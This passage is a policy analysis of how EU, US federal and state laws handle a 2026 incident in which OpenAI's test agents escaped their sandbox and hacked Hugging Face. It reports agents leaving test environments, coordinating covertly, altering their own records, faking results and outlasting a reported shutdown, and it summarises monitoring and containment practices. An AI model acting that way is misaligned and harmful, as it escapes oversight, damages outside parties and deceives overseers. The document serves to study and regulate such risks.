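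The high threshold was partly a political choice. Legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The final text does not require anyone to report a hack that harmed nobody.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the beginning of 2027 and shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena found that both laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so they will speed up reports without making many more events reportable. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no breakout had yet clearly met the definition.

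Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to get an independent audit of their compliance every year from 2028, as Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie explains.

### Why American hacking law fits badly

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done to Hugging Face what OpenAI's agents did, it would probably be a crime under the Act and would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions.

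When an agent does the same thing without instruction, it is hard to find anyone with the required intent. The agent is not a legal person, so prosecutors cannot charge it. OpenAI's staff did intend the agents to hack, but only the targets in the test.

The Act's offence of recklessly causing damage also requires intentional access, so carelessness alone isn't enough. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on July 7, two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. A prosecutor might call the restart reckless, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's servers.

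British law has a similar problem. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that one offence in the Computer Misuse Act covers "causing an act to be done", which could describe setting an agent to work. The offence also covers recklessness about the damage, but the firm doubts that it applies to someone who didn't know the agent would attack an outside computer. The firm expects fewer difficulties with civil claims for compensation, where courts can ask whether the company took proper care.

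Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken out. They add that Gemini broke into the three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Bills before Congress would require incident reports, but none has become law, and the White House's agreement with AI companies is voluntary.

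### The Hugging Face dates under each law

On July 19, OpenAI received the alert that led it to discover its role, and on July 20 it told Hugging Face that the two companies' incidents were probably connected. The table counts each deadline from July 20. Counting from July 19 would make each date one day earlier.

| Law | Position in July 2026 | Did the attack qualify? | Time allowed | Last day to report |
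|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duty in force, but no enforcement powers until August 2 | Disputed | "Without undue delay"; five days under the Code of Practice | July 25, if it qualified |
| California SB 53 | In force | No, according to state officials | 15 days | August 4, if it had qualified |
| New York RAISE Act | Not in force until 2027 | Probably not, as the definition matches California's | 72 hours | July 23, if the law had applied |
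| Illinois SB 315 | Not in force until 2027 | Probably not, for the same reason | 72 hours | July 23, if the law had applied |
| US federal law | No clear duty to report | Not applicable | None | None |

OpenAI would have met the initial deadlines under all these rules. It briefed the Commission before its public statement of July 21, although the briefing may not have included everything the code requires in a first report. The later deadlines would have mattered more. If the incident ended on July 29, when OpenAI found the last version of the main model still running, the final report under the code would have been due by September 27.

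On July 5 OpenAI learned that agents had gained administrator-level control of one of its own services. It would have had a good argument that it didn't have to report this, because the takeover had not yet caused any of the four harms in the Act's definition. But if the takeover alone counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the code's five-day deadline would have fallen on July 10, the day agents first got into Hugging Face accounts. A report that day might have led the AI Office to ask whether it was safe to continue.

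The victim of such an attack can have a clearer duty to report than the company whose agents carried it out. Under EU data protection law, an organisation that suffers a breach of personal data must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires the organisations it covers to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. HSF Kramer explains that both sets of rules apply whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. Whether they applied to Hugging Face, an American company, would depend on the data and services affected.

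### Which laws require containment

None of these laws specifies a containment measure, such as cutting a test network off from the internet or watching an evaluation as it runs. The EU Act imposes the strongest duties. A provider must mitigate systemic risk and keep its model adequately secure, but it can choose how. The Commission has asked about environments that models can't break out of, which suggests that it regards containment as part of those duties. If the research exemption covers internal tests, however, the duties don't apply to the kind of testing in which the Hugging Face agents escaped.

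SB 53 mainly regulates how developers manage risk. A large developer's published framework must cover the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. The developer decides what to do about that risk, but it can face a penalty for breaking its own plan. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind this approach in *Trust but Verify*. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise describes California as choosing transparency over direct controls.

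AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws in much the same way as California's, as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's yearly audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own safety framework, but they won't necessarily strengthen a weak one.

California came close to a more direct rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local he believed it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

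## The case for binding containment standards

Supporters of binding standards argue that governments should not leave precautions to the company running a test when carelessness can harm others. In 2026, much of the damage fell on outsiders who had no contract with the developer through which to ask for better isolation. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in the test that put OpenAI's agents on its servers, could not inspect the sandbox beforehand, and stood to gain little from the results.

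Mitiga's co-founder writes in TechRadar that between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or tests, and that about half reached an outside party. He thinks the true total is above 80. The counts are his own, but even the lower figure would mean that some 15 cases reached other people's systems or staff. Some of those outsiders could not realistically have protected themselves, since a police department, for example, has to accept tips from strangers.

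Supporters argue that developers' good intentions are not enough because developers compete with each other. To isolate a test properly, staff have to build the environment, check the connections and stop work when an alarm goes off. A developer that does all this loses days to a rival that doesn't. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage by applying to both.

The evidence for this step is mostly indirect. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Companies that want everyone to slow down but are reluctant to do it alone are behaving as the argument predicts. But they were discussing the pace of research, not sandboxes. OpenAI's quick restart of its cyber evaluations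 in July also looks like haste, though the timeline doesn't show whether rivals influenced it.

Some supporters make a claim that seems to conflict with this one. A backer quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu said that developers able to monitor and shut down their agents will ship faster and win customers. If so, companies would probably adopt these controls without a law. Both claims can be true if customers reward control in the products they buy but cannot see how a developer runs its internal tests.

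Supporters also point out that the companies had warnings. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble in May and June, but testing continued. On this view, OpenAI had enough information but no rule requiring someone senior to act on it. The argument is weaker for Anthropic, where nobody had noticed the open connection. A duty to respond to warnings does little if a company isn't looking for them, so a standard would also have to require monitoring.

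Finally, Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, argues in Common Dreams that the required controls should increase with an agent's powers, such as the ability to run code, log in to a protected database or spend money. He was responding to a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban systems that surpass human cognition. These powers are easier for a regulator to measure than whether a model has crossed that line, which developers could spend years disputing.

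The comparison is persuasive, but incidents in 2026 showed that permissions can be hard to observe too. Anthropic believed that its test models had no internet access, and would presumably have told an inspector so in good faith. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission. Because a list of permissions records only what the operator intended, an inspector would have to test the connection itself, which is still much easier than measuring intelligence.

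### What a standard would contain

The ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on October 16 are voluntary, but a legislator could turn many of them into rules with little rewriting. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision.

The agencies say that before a run, operators should give agents only the access the task needs, a principle known as least privilege. Agents should reach only approved network addresses, through a gateway that the operator monitors, and should work on single-use machines where possible. According to the National Law Review, operators should design these controls expecting agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in them. Operators should also hold drills, bring in outside auditors and assess the risks of each run, although one assessment can cover several runs.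 The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that a run should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

During a run, operators should watch the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, and keep the monitors and logs out of the agent's reach. Operators can plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches something outside its bounds. The agencies also advise treating a model's output as a possible attack on the monitor reading it.

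If an agent exceeds its limits, the operator should shut down the affected run automatically, pause similar agents and cancel any credentials they obtained. Staff should preserve the model and the logs for investigators. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Before restarting, the operator should confirm that each control works and that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. The operator should record the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

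Finally, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems it only passed through to reach another target. The agencies also ask for voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses, beyond what the law requires.

An inspector could check much of this directly, such as whether a list of approved addresses exists and when a drill took place. Other parts are too vague for a statute. Leaders who are satisfied with almost any risk would comply with the practice on sign-off, so a binding version would have to name the responsible officer and specify the evidence that officer must have seen. The phrase "where possible" would also need a limit, or companies would claim that single-use machines were rarely possible.

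A more substantive gap, according to the TechRadar piece, is that the agencies' list of things to monitor leaves out the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on other systems. This omission matters more in a hospital or a bank than in a sealed test, because the agent's login there may be the most dangerous thing it has. The National Law Review's lawyers expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, which could give them some force in court before any legislature acts.

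The practices mix the three kinds of rule, so supporters of binding standards don't need to choose one kind for everything. The list of approved addresses is a prescriptive rule, the ability to stop an agent is a performance requirement, and the risk assessments and sign-off are management requirements.

### The proposals in Congress and California

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its models' part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could fine a company up to $2 million a day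 for violations, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, defended the bill by arguing that no current law guarantees that developers can shut their systems down. Shutting a system down can be harder than it sounds. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found a version of the main model still running six days after staff had reported a full stop.

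But a developer could comply with the bill and still run a badly isolated test. The bill sets a performance rule for stopping a model but doesn't restrict where the model may go before someone stops it. It also counts an event as an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and nearly all the known incidents of 2026 happened in tests. The Hugging Face attack might therefore not have triggered the 15-day reporting duty or the power to order a shutdown. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The draft is dated July 13, before anyone had disclosed the attack, which may explain the poor fit. In an August interview republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu still cited models' unauthorised hacks as the reason to pass the bill this year.

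The Stop Rogue AI Act is aimed at organisations that have AI agents running on their networks. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want NIST to write standards for listing every agent on a network, verifying who built it, monitoring it and revoking its access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into the agents they buy and deploy (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). The standards would be voluntary for everyone else, and NIST would have a year to write them (Sabin, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

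This bill comes closest of the federal bills to containment in the everyday sense, because it concerns what an agent may reach and who can take that access away. But it would bind only part of the market, and it does not clearly cover a developer's internal tests, even if the developer sells to the government. Its supporters include the security company Palo Alto Networks and the internet-domain company GoDaddy, which may well find customers among organisations trying to comply.

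The most elaborate proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would create three tiers of developer. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has revenue above $50 million would have to publish a risk framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. The top tier starts at $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue. Those developers would need a government-licensed auditor to assess continuously whether their precautions are adequate, with a report at least every six months.

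If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

This is a management rule checked by a licensed auditor. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, it explicitly covers internal use. Its reporting duty is broader than the one in California's law because it includes loss of control of a model even when no one is harmed, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". It addresses containment less directly, because its duties to reduce risk concern catastrophes, with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as in California's law. An auditor could reasonably conclude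 that a leaky sandbox makes a catastrophe more likely, but a developer could reply that an attack the size of the Hugging Face one falls far below the threshold.

Senator Mark Warner's bills concern other stages of an agent's life. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes a Secure AI Development Act that would require testing in a secure environment before release but leave incident reporting voluntary. According to PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, developers would have to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before releasing it, or pay at least $100,000 a day. This prescriptive rule about release would not govern the months of internal testing beforehand, when the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the July attack was in use.

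Warner's AI AGENT Act would set privacy and security standards for consumer agents and create a federal registry of trusted ones. Registered agents would gain secure access to major online platforms, so the bill would expand some agents' access in exchange for conditions on their behavior. Warner has since introduced a third bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

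In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. A duty of care is the loosest sort of performance rule, because a company learns exactly what it required only when a regulator or court rules on it, and whether it required containment would depend on that ruling. The senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic risks on October 7, according to Grande (2026) in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

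California's recommendations come nearest to a binding containment standard for developers. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked for them in September and wanted, among other things, a wider reporting duty that would include loss-of-control incidents. The report he released on November 18 proposes that the state set baseline standards for all stages of a model's life, including training, and that independent bodies verify compliance. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) quotes a call for "verified risk-containment protocols", but in context these are protocols for shutting models down. Isolation would become compulsory only if the state wrote it into the baseline standards.

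State officials could also order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect before any court reviewed it, though officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, companies would have 48 hours to report critical incidents, instead of the current 15 days.

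| Proposal | Kind of rule | Does it require containment? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Performance | Only the means to stop a model | Introduced in the House in July; not passed |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Depends on the standards NIST writes | Limits on agents' access, binding only for federal agencies and contractors | Announced in September; not passed |
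| FRONTIER Act | Management, with licensed auditors | Indirectly, where needed to prevent a catastrophe | Introduced in July; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Prescriptive | No; it requires testing before release | Introduced in July; not passed |
| AI AGENT Act (Warner) | Registration, with technical standards | Security conditions for consumer agents | Introduced in July; not passed |
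| Senate "duty of care" | Performance, with a power to block releases | Unclear | No text published by mid-September |
| California's recommendations | Management, with state baseline standards | Shutdown, and isolation if the baseline includes it | Not binding; legislators can propose bills from December 7 |

The November elections changed the prospects of all the federal proposals. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan may advance a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. The original would have stopped states from imposing their own new duties in the same area, but the revised version would override only weaker state laws and would expand incident reporting.

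President Trump remains an obstacle to federal rules because he dismissed the September calls for a slowdown and the new majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. California's incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. The first binding rule is therefore more likely to come from California than from the federal government.

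### An illustration in three tiers

None of these proposals specifies which controls a particular agent would need. The hypothetical example below adapts requirements from the ten practices and applies them to three systems, following Tsipursky's idea that controls should increase with an agent's powers.

| Requirement | Memo summariser | Coding agent with internet access | Cyber evaluation with safeguards reduced |
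|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Only the service that runs the model | Approved addresses, through a monitored gateway | No outside connection, with a check before each run |
| Credentials | None | Its own short-lived login for one project | Only for simulated targets |
| Logs | Ordinary software records | Every action, stored beyond the agent's reach | The same, with someone watching during the run |
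| Means to stop | Closing the program | A command that ends the run and cancels the login | Automatic stop on contact outside the test, plus a manual one |
| Drills | None | Yearly | Before the first run, then every three months |
| Outside audit | None | Random checks | Yearly, including suppliers |
| Sign-off | None | The manager responsible for the project | A named senior executive |

The summariser shortens a memo that an employee gives it. Someone could distort the summary by hiding instructions in the memo, but the program cannot send the memo anywhere. Its operator would only have to keep a record of its tools. If an employee then switched on web browsing, the summariser would move up to the second tier, and the operator would have to notice the change. Failing to notice would probably be the most common violation, since switching on browsing takes only one change of settings.

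The coding agent has to download software from public registries but rarely needs to publish there, so the operator could allow downloads and require human approval for publishing. In one of Anthropic's tests, a Claude model published a harmful package, which shows why publishing needs a stricter rule. Approval should also cover deleting data and changing live services, but little else, because a person who has to approve fifty routine steps a day will soon approve them without reading. Smaller firms could sensibly start by introducing agents gradually and continually reassessing the threats, as the US and four allied governments advised in May (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*).

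In the third tier, the duties would fall on whoever runs the test, whatever their revenue, so they would cover Irregular and the AI Security Institute as well as OpenAI. The institute's July evaluation needed a live connection to be realistic, so an absolute ban on live connections would have ruled it out. An exception could allow such tests if the agents had written limits on what they may do online and a person watched throughout.

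Anthropic's tests of everyday tasks are a harder case because they weren't meant to measure hacking, yet a model submitted visa applications to the State Department. Under this scheme, those tests would fall in the second tier because the agents could act on live websites. The operator would have to add submitting official forms to the list of actions that need human approval.

### Can a law define an agent?

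Opponents object that "agent" has no clear boundary. A company may run a scheduled program that uses a model to sort invoices and then pays the ones the model approves. Whether that involves "little human direction" is a matter of degree, and a bank may have thousands of such programs. Companies could redesign their products to avoid a narrow definition, while a broad one would cover ordinary office software.

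Supporters can answer that a statute can work without defining "agent". It can require certain controls for any AI system able to make payments or log in to outside services, whatever its maker calls it. If the requirements are tiered, wrongly including a summariser in the lowest tier would create only a little paperwork. Most of the expense would come from moving from the first tier to the second, and companies would argue about where to draw that line.

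Groups of agents are a more serious difficulty. OpenAI had not meant its agents to communicate, yet they did. A regulator who assessed each agent's permissions separately would have missed what they could do by sharing discoveries. A rule could count the combined permissions of all agents that can communicate, but the operator would have to know which ones can.

The objection is weakest for cyber evaluations, because an organisation knows when it has switched off a model's safeguards and told it to attack something. A legislature that doubted it could define agents in general could start with these evaluations, where the worst known incidents happened.

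### Do written standards age too fast?

Models change within months, but regulators usually need longer than that to write a rule. The sponsors of the main bills have tried to allow for this. CISA would update the Kill Switch Act's definitions every year. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review the minimum requirements yearly, and an auditor would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing auditors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which advocates independent verification of AI, welcomes competition among auditors to improve their methods.

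These provisions help but have weaknesses. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them back under it. The timetable is also slow. Officials would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, whereas OpenAI's agents went from the first warning signs to the Hugging Face break-in in two months.

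It would be better to put only durable duties in the statute. Checking that a test network is closed before a run and telling the people affected afterwards will make sense however capable models become. Agencies can keep the technical detail in guidance, which NIST already plans to revise as it learns more, according to MeriTalk. A law that relied on a person to stop an agent could become outdated sooner than one that required an automatic stop, because agent failures might unfold faster than people can react, as participants in a NIST workshop warned.

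Leaving the detail to auditors makes the standards depend on the auditors' independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies because they want to be invited back. California's panel suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies. Companies would then no longer choose their auditors, though under the panel's plan they would still pay them.

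## The case for relying on incident reporting and liability

Some people who want governments to act doubt that anyone yet knows which technical rules to write. They would require companies to report incidents and pay for the damage, but let companies choose their own precautions for now. If the reports later show which precautions work, legislators can write rules based on that evidence.

The Hugging Face attack gives this argument some support. OpenAI's agents coordinated through a service meant to let them install software. An official drafting containment rules in early 2026 would have had little reason to expect agents to leave each other messages there. Agents first did so in May, and a report that month would have alerted officials and other developers to this use of the service.

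In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues make a similar argument about AI that automates AI research. They worry that government may regulate badly, so they look for measures that impose little burden even if the danger proves small, and they begin with transparency. Incident reporting is clearly such a measure. Liability can cost a company a great deal, but only after its agents have hurt someone.

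Few people favour relying on incident reporting and liability alone. Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who has pushed hardest for liability, also wants a federal testing programme.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

The most complete plan for better reporting is *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI. Kara notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, victims, government testers and the companies themselves, not through reporting laws.

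Kara's first recommendation is to make near misses reportable, since current laws mostly leave them out. Under such a rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the takeover of its internal service, which it discovered on July 5, days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

People define near misses differently, however. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines them as events that could have hurt someone but didn't. The July 5 takeover was a near miss by that definition, but under the US agencies' October definition it was already a control incident, because the agents had broken OpenAI's limits. The agencies' wording would probably work better in a statute, since a company can tell more easily whether an agent broke a limit than what might have happened next. The statute would still need a reporting threshold. Anthropic's software flagged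 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and an agency could not read even a small fraction of that many alerts.

The second recommendation extends reporting to training, evaluation and internal use. This would settle the argument over whether the EU's research exemption covers a case like Hugging Face, where the main model was never on the market.

Kara also wants independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough. EU law lets a developer investigate itself, but the developer may not know why its safeguards failed, or may not want to say.

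The fourth recommendation is more reliable attribution, or tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. An identifier that victims could look up might have saved several days, but only if the agents couldn't remove or fake it. Criminals running their own agents would leave the identifier out.

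Fifth, the law should specify which data developers must preserve, since investigations depend on complete records. Anthropic's staff missed a break-in during their first search because some transcripts were missing from the set they searched.

The sixth recommendation is to test safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a useful report describes what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to establish. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had already proposed safe harbours, along with a kind of deposit that developers would get back in instalments for reporting in good faith.

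Under Kara's last recommendation, developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, officials would check that they had fixed it, and other companies would learn from the failure. An outside check might have caught OpenAI's incomplete repair after the July 5 takeover. But to judge whether the new controls are good enough, an official needs some standard of containment, even an unwritten one. The recommendation is therefore a step towards the rules that supporters of this approach hope to postpone.

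### What METR's president asked of the Senate

Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified on September 30 before a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter urged the government and companies to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and when agents behave in unwanted ways.

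Painter also warned that agents now do so much so quickly that people often can't supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on other AI systems to watch them. Incident reports alone would not show whether this monitoring works, because a monitor that misses an incident produces no report. The monitors would also have to be deliberately tested.

Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

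### The METR and Redwood inquiry as a trial run

METR's work at OpenAI shows what an outside investigation can achieve when the company consents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the two organisations agreed on July 29 to an inquiry into seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had encouraged the misbehaviour.

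Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They found gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They began with about 285 transcripts and ended with about 1,300. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

| Subject | What the investigators could examine |
|---|---|
| Agents' actions and reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts, unredacted according to OpenAI |
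| Messages between agents | The contents of the main message board |
| Staff | Nine researchers, interviewed in some depth |
| The main model | No access; OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either |
| OpenAI's internal systems | No direct access; they could ask for further data |
| Dates | June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later |
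| Safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its repairs | Out of scope |
| How the behaviour arose in training | Out of scope |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information and limited direct quotations of agents' reasoning to thirty |

Outsiders learned much from the inquiry that they could not have learned otherwise, including how hundreds of agents divided up work and how some altered their own records. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no legal duty to let anyone in or to publish so much. METR reported that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

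But the inquiry did not establish when OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. That question matters most for liability. Hawley called it reckless of OpenAI to let the tests continue, and on September 9 he gave the company until October 1 to hand over documents. In a letter the same day, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026, citing *The New York Times*). Representative Greg Casar had asked for the logs and did not get them (Office of Representative Casar).

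METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They acknowledged that this affected some of their drafting and redaction choices, but they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have faced that trade-off.

Legal powers would not make the amount of data manageable. Many transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. METR found no sign that it lied but was not confident it would have noticed. A government investigator would also have to use AI, preferably a model from another developer.

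For serious incidents, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, run the models involved and study the training data. Arnold and Llerena would go further and create a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. They argue, in comments that Common Dreams quotes, that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise. Such a body would need to find staff, and METR itself has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

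Voluntary outside evaluation is spreading. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter.

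### Hawley's argument for product liability

Hawley argues that an AI agent is a product, and that companies that sell faulty products pay for the injuries they cause. He summarized this at the hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Under this approach, the government doesn't need to know how to build a sandbox, because a company that expects to pay for break-ins has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent them.

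Senator Hawley has announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Current hacking law is hard to apply to AI agents because it requires intent.

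"Reckless" may be a poor choice for Hawley's purpose. It usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than a defect or simple carelessness. Anthropic didn't know that its test models had an open internet connection, so a court might well find that mistake careless but not reckless. If the bill replaced ordinary claims, some victims could be worse off.

Product liability also fits internal tests badly, because it generally applies to companies that sell or distribute something. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Someone harmed by such a test would more naturally sue for negligence, which, according to Keith (2026) in *Panel*, requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. OpenAI's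 response to the June alert would help a plaintiff show a lack of care. A recognised injury could be harder to prove, because courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that existing law offers several routes to compensation, including negligence, product liability and consumer protection. But he expected the case law to be confusing and wanted Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. Liu describes the proposal as covering physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure, so probably none of the known incidents of 2026 would have qualified.

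Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on September 29, in a California court under the state's computer-access law. It wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, and isn't asking for compensation. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", though it accepted that the breach was serious. If the group wins, the order would work much like a performance rule on containment, but a judge would write it and it would apply only to OpenAI.

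The separate Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and assess the risk of incidents such as loss of control, but it would not create liability. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators pressed for a vote in mid-September, but that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled the House would do nothing on AI before the elections. Like the other federal bills, this one will need reintroducing in January if Congress doesn't pass it first.

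### Shavell's test for choosing liability or regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation is better at getting people to take sensible precautions.

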